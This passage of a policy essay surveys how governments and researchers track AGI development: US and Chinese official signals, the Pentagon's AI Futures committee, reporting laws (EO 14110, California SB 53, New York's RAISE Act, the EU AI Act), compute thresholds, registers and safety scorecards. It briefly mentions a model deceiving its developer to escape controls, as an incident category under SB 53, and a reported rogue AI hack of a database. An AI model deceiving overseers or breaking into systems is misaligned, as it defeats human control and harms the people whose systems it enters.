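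The essay is evidence that people close to the leadership take the danger of AGI seriously, which might make a reckless race less likely. It also implies that they think AGI is possible, which a government has to believe before it would try to build it. A government could fear AGI and still pursue it, as several American companies have. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials can now discuss openly than of what the state is funding.

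The public evidence shows that several Chinese companies want to build AGI and that the state supports some research towards it, but it does not show a crash programme to build AGI first.

### How Washington might look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who applied the commission's method to the United States would find many statements to quote. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January strategy memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, Harrigan (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the Pentagon study the value of running its own "centralized, highly secure" project to develop AGI. In September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" along with its accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White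 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the policy of working with these companies instead of regulating them.

The analyst could make a stronger case from these sources than the commission made about China, but parts of it would still be misleading. The commission can only advise Congress, and Pat Harrigan, one of 435 members of the House of Representatives, proposed only studying a project. Americans know their own system well enough to give such evidence little weight, but they are much less likely to know which Chinese speeches and plans to treat the same way.

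### Who has to assess foreign AGI work

Congress has given the Pentagon the job of finding out whether governments are pursuing AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the Pentagon's head of intelligence.

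The committee must assess how America's adversaries might use AI over various periods, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI. The word "any" is welcome because it allows the committee to conclude that there is none. The committee must also analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and work out how to defend against it. The deputy secretary must send a report of the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified and public, but may have a classified annex. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

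Lawfare noted that Congress left AGI undefined. The committee could find that China is pursuing AGI if it counts every large language model as AGI, or that China isn't if it counts only systems that match humans at everything. Readers will need to know which definition the committee used to compare its findings with anyone else's.

It is also unclear how much work the committee will do. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its senior members may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the plans, but by 30 June the Pentagon had not said publicly whether the committee existed, though it had no legal duty to do so.

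The committee also has a potential conflict of interest. Congress asked it to judge the foreign threat and to plan the Pentagon's use of AGI, including the money and staff needed. A more alarming assessment would support a larger request. During the missile-gap debate, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did.

Some proposals for the 2027 defence act would make the monitoring permanent. One, in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), would add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's existing annual report on China's military, so the assessment would not depend on a temporary committee.

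Harrigan proposed a more ambitious effort, in which a Pentagon unit would continuously track AGI work in China and other adversary countries. The unit would use reporting from the CIA and other intelligence agencies and produce a classified assessment at least once a year. It would also keep a secret database of China's military AI programmes, listing their key people, institutional links, suppliers and likely timetables. The database would resemble a GCRI survey with access to intelligence, except that it would select programmes for their military use instead of a declared aim of building AGI. Harrigan also defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including cyber attack, persuasion and research.

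### What open sources can settle

Open sources are much better at showing that something exists than that it does not. A published budget for a national AGI laboratory would settle the question. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how well governments keep secrets. An analyst might start with a 20% suspicion that a country has a secret AGI programme. If such a programme would leave public traces half the time, finding none should lower the suspicion to 11%. If it would leave traces only a tenth of the time, finding none should lower it only to 18%. In the earlier example, a government that dreaded coming second would hold back if its estimate were 11% but race if it were 18%.

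The visibility of an AGI programme would depend on the technology. A state that tried to reach AGI with very large language models would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can find a data centre in satellite photographs, estimate its power supply and look for purchases of equipment, but they can't tell from this whether its computers are training an AGI or doing other work, such as recommending videos. A small laboratory working on a brain-inspired design might be almost undetectable. If the CSET researchers are right that China is backing several routes to AGI, its most important projects may not be the easiest to observe.

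Intelligence agencies can get the answer wrong too, even with access to secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had realised. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but after the 2003 invasion investigators found that it was not. Inspectors in Iraq got closer to the truth both times, but no country currently lets foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories to check what it is building.

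The Pentagon committee's report could still improve the public evidence if its unclassified part identifies a Chinese AGI programme, the agency running it or its budget. A general statement that China seeks to lead in advanced AI would add little to what the State Council published in 2017.

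## Reporting laws, registers and scorecards

GCRI could use only what projects chose to publish. A government can order a company to answer questions, and since 2023 several governments have done so or tried to. Their laws mostly depend on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, rather than on whether a company says it wants to build AGI. Where intention matters, it is usually the intention to carry out a particular training run.

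### Executive Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential "dual-use foundation models". The term covered large models, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition did not mention AGI or a company's goals.

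Companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous behaviour. Until the secretary set permanent conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

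Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and power. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A regulator with a complete list of these clusters would have known most of the places where a company could quickly train a covered model.

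The Commerce Department began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Officials therefore needed a list of likely developers before sending it. In September, the department proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

The proposal gave "intent" a practical meaning by requiring a company to report if it planned, within six months, to start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a large cluster. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, would cover plans up to 15 October. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with no further plans would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so officials would also have learned when a company dropped its plans, which GCRI had to infer from old websites.

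The proposal covered individuals and nearly every kind of institution on GCRI's list, since "company" included universities, research centres and any other organised group. But the threshold excluded almost all of them. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded it, all of them rich technology companies, and that the threshold was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use". The answers were to be confidential, so the public would have learned little more than that range.

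Omaar (2024) criticised the proposed rule's reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), ending the federal duty to report planned training.

Trump signed a narrower order, number 14409, in June 2026. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a process for setting the thresholds. A critic quoted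 in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* worried that classified thresholds would leave researchers unsure whether the order applied to their work. That would be a serious fault in a compulsory rule but matters less in a voluntary one. The larger limitation is that a review a month before release shows the government what a company has built but not what it plans to build next.

### The triggers in California, New York and the EU

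California was the first American state to fill part of the gap, with SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that has only planned a run does not yet qualify. The count includes the original run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and, if training is under way, the compute the developer "intends to use".

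The definition involves intention in one other way, by requiring a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output". A very large model designed only to forecast the weather would not count. This is the closest SB 53 comes to GCRI's distinction between AGI and narrow AI.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

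New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version follows California's definitions. Governor Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

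The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) added a register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and applies earlier in a model's life. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. The preamble explains that companies have to allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Act sets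 no minimum revenue. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or number of users justify it, and it must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
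| Revenue | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties | No minimum |
| Does planned training count? | Only after training has begun | Only after training has begun | Yes, once it is known that the model will cross the threshold |
| Who reports | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same, plus registration for large ones | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
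| Main routine reports | Risk framework, model reports, summaries of internal risks | The same, plus ownership and contacts | Notification, technical documents, risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

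### One training run under each law

Suppose a start-up with offices in San Francisco and New York had revenue of $40 million in 2026. On 11 January 2027 its board approves a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training starts on 1 June, and the company releases the model in America and Europe on 1 November. The table includes the abandoned Commerce Department rule for comparison.

| Event | Commerce rule (never adopted) | EU | California | New York |
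|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January: board approves the run | Notice due on 15 January | Notice due by 25 January, on a strict reading | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 June: training starts | Quarterly updates continue | Notice due by 15 June at the latest | Must report critical safety incidents | Must report critical safety incidents |
| 1 November: release | Quarterly updates continue | Full duties for a model with systemic risk | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts about the model |

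The EU date depends on when the start-up knows that its model will cross the threshold. If its board has approved the run and reserved the chips, it arguably knows in January. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission advises providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so by June the start-up could hardly claim that it didn't know.

The start-up does not appear on New York's register because its revenue is too low. It has some duties in both New York and California, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's are up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the Commission could fine the start-up as much as €15 million.

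If the start-up belonged to a company with revenue of $2 billion, it would count as large from the day training began. It would have to publish a risk framework and register in New York by 1 June. Filing early would be sensible because New York's wording is slightly circular. A company must register before it develops a frontier model, but it becomes a frontier developer only when it starts to train one.

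Suppose the start-up keeps its original owners but never releases the model, using it only to design a better one. The EU's duties apply to companies that put a model on the market, so they might not cover one used only internally. Neither state would receive a routine report, because only large developers have to submit summaries of their internal risks. California would learn about the model only after a critical safety incident, a tip from the public or a complaint from an employee.

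When Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024, it announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. A company that kept to such a plan would have little or no revenue and nothing to release, so it could have the lightest duties of any frontier developer even if it declared the most ambitious aim in the industry.

### What counts as an incident

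A duty to report incidents is only as useful as the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" involves one of the following:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
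- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

An AI agent that broke into a database without hurting anyone would usually meet none of these conditions. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's AI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

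*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the law chiefly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so they design and disclose the safety measures, and officials then check the disclosures. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

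That choice could change, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A declared intention to build AGI does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, since nobody outside the company can check whether the declaration is sincere.

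California and New York may soon go further. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits, give regulators more power to examine models during development, and possibly limit the computing power that AI companies use. To enforce such a limit, a state would need to know who has large clusters, which the 2023 order required companies to report.

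### The federal bills of 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article published that month in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would regulate, and therefore in what the regulator would need to know about developers.

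Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator would mainly need a test of which models count as advanced. It could rely on developers to apply, because releases are public and an unapproved one would be easy to notice. But a developer that kept its best model private might have no reason to apply.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would have to decide which companies to enter, ideally before they finish a dangerous model. It could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but these would be meaningless unless it knew about all the leading developers. Of the three proposals, this one most needs something like a project survey. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for new developers to appear.

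Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend more on which models the regulator chose to evaluate and was willing to block.

### Compute, spending or the company

Training compute has become the usual trigger for reporting because companies can calculate it in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Compute also doesn't depend on how developers describe their work, so a company that replaces "AGI" with another term still has to report, while a hobbyist who writes "AGI" on a website does not. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

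Compute thresholds can miss capable models that were trained efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time. A list of declared AGI projects would have included DeepSeek, even though V3 would have fallen below all three laws' thresholds.

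Compute used after training causes a similar difficulty. Many recent models give better answers when they reason for longer, but the computing power this takes does not count towards a training threshold.

Thresholds also become outdated. Better methods let models below the threshold do what once required a model above it, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips bring ordinary models above it, which is a reason to raise it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The Commerce Department had expected at most 15 companies to qualify in 2024. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. However, a company can't be sure where a relative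 threshold lies unless it knows how much compute its rivals have used.

Compute thresholds are particularly poor at identifying future leaders. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most impressive language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, a thirtieth of today's EU threshold and a three-hundredth of the American ones. Any of these thresholds would have produced an empty list in 2020, whereas GCRI's survey included both OpenAI and DeepMind. The comparison is a little unfair because lawmakers in 2020 would have chosen a lower threshold, but they would have had to guess it when few people expected scale to matter so much.

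Spending is easier for non-specialists to understand, and accountants can audit it. New York's original $100 million test would have exempted anyone who trained a large model for less, protecting universities and small companies. But the test weakens as computing prices fall. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, which is above the limit. If the price halves, the same run costs $70 million and the law no longer applies, although the model is just as capable. Companies could also dispute which costs belong to which model, especially if several models share the same data and failed experiments.

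Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead of the model. For example, a law might apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, rather than from one training run passing a threshold. This behavior includes how the company protects its secrets, what it does with unreleased models and how it tests new methods. A company-wide rule also avoids disputes over whether an updated model counts as a new one.

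This kind of test can miss small teams. In 2020 a $1 billion test would have covered Google but not OpenAI. It could also cover a company that has no general model but spends heavily on AI to recommend videos or set prices. California and New York combine the approaches, using compute to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide who has the most duties. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it leaves the same gap for companies like the $40 million start-up.

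### Registers and a draft treaty

New York's register will be the closest official equivalent in the United States to GCRI's list. Registration opened in November 2026, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The entries will be more reliable than GCRI's on ownership, because a privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%. They will not record goals, military connections or whether the company publishes its code.

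The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. A company with revenue of $500 million that failed to register for a full year would owe $365,000, or 0.07% of its revenue, which is too little to deter it on its own. But the state can impose other penalties too, and a large company would presumably rather register than explain to customers why it hadn't.

China already has a much longer register. Since 2023, companies have had to file many generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public, and the agency publishes the names. It had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Outsiders can use the list to see which Chinese companies run chatbots, and it would have helped GCRI, whose search was weak in China. But the rules exist largely to control the content that services provide to the public, and they don't apply to research that a company keeps to itself.

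Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national American registry of large models in 2023. They wanted government to see what companies were building before it decided how to regulate them. Without a national registry, states could still pool what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests exchanging confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already share. New York is well placed to begin because its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

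In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more drastic proposal, a draft international agreement to be led by the United States and China. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Clusters with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (an Nvidia model common in 2024) would have to move to facilities that inspectors could watch.

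If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned level, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration would be little use for evading the ban. But it could pass 10²² operations in about 18 days, so some training that the agreement is meant to monitor could still escape notice. The registration rule would also affect many university departments, since 16 such chips cost roughly half a million dollars.

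The draft would be far stricter than any existing law. Its limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU requires notification, and several companies had passed the draft's limit by 2023. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They also warn that better methods could make the limits less effective, so the draft would ban some research as well as large training runs.

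Intention matters again under the research ban. An inspector can count chips without knowing their purpose, but the same mathematical paper might help someone build a superintelligence or a translation app. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of research from researchers' plans, funding and employers. A list of groups that had declared an interest in superintelligence would be an obvious place to start, although the ban would give those groups a reason to stop declaring it.

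### Grading developers on their declared aims

A company's declared aim can also be useful to people who don't know whether the company will achieve it. If a company says it will build a superintelligence, it is fair to ask how it plans to control one, whatever its chances of success. Asking this doesn't require inferring success from intention, as a project survey does.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to do this. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies, the same eight that Aguirre, who leads the institute, lists as intending to build AGI. Staff used published material and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Eight outside experts then gave the companies letter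 grades, and the institute averaged them. On its scale, a C is worth 2 points and a D 1 point.

| Company | Overall grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

The index distinguishes between companies that GCRI's coding would have treated alike, since most of them do enough safety work to count as "active".

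Existential safety is the domain that deals with plans for AGI. Its indicators include whether a company has published a strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, what technical safety research it does, and how it would monitor and restrain its models. No company received higher than a D. In the previous edition, in July 2025, Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five companies an F. The institute contrasted these grades with the companies' predictions that they would reach AGI within a decade.

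Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, said he wanted proof that a company could keep the yearly risk of losing control below one in a hundred million, which he compared to the standard for nuclear reactors. No company could prove this now, because there is no accepted way to calculate the risk. The low grades therefore partly reflect the state of the science. A company could publish everything it knew about controlling a superintelligence and still lack an adequate plan.

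The overall grade largely hides this problem. With six equally weighted domains, raising existential safety from a D to an A would add only half a point to a company's score. Anthropic's would rise from 2.67 to 3.17, roughly from a C+ to a B. For a reader who cares mainly about AGI, the existential safety grade is a better guide than the average.

Another weakness of such scorecards is that they reward disclosure, which is easier to grade than safety. After the July edition, Google DeepMind objected that the index did not capture all of its safety work. That may well be true, but an outside grader can hardly give credit for work the company keeps secret. The institute cautioned that Chinese companies have different rules and publishing habits, so their low grades may be a poorer measure of how carefully they work.

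The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The outside graders limit its influence on the results, but the institute chooses the graders and the indicators. Someone who thought fast progress was safest would have designed a different index.

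Comparing another scorecard gives some idea of how much these choices matter. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated five of the same companies on how well they managed risk. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's July edition also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it put Meta last of these five, where SaferAI put it third. Neither scorecard rated any company highly, and their disagreement makes them a poor basis for ranking Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI.

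Published promises now also have some legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own risk framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. A grader who finds a broken promise can therefore report it to the state's attorney general as well as publicize it. These rules do not cover a company's aims. A developer that promised to build AGI for the benefit of everyone, and then built it mainly for its shareholders, would not violate SB 53 by doing so.
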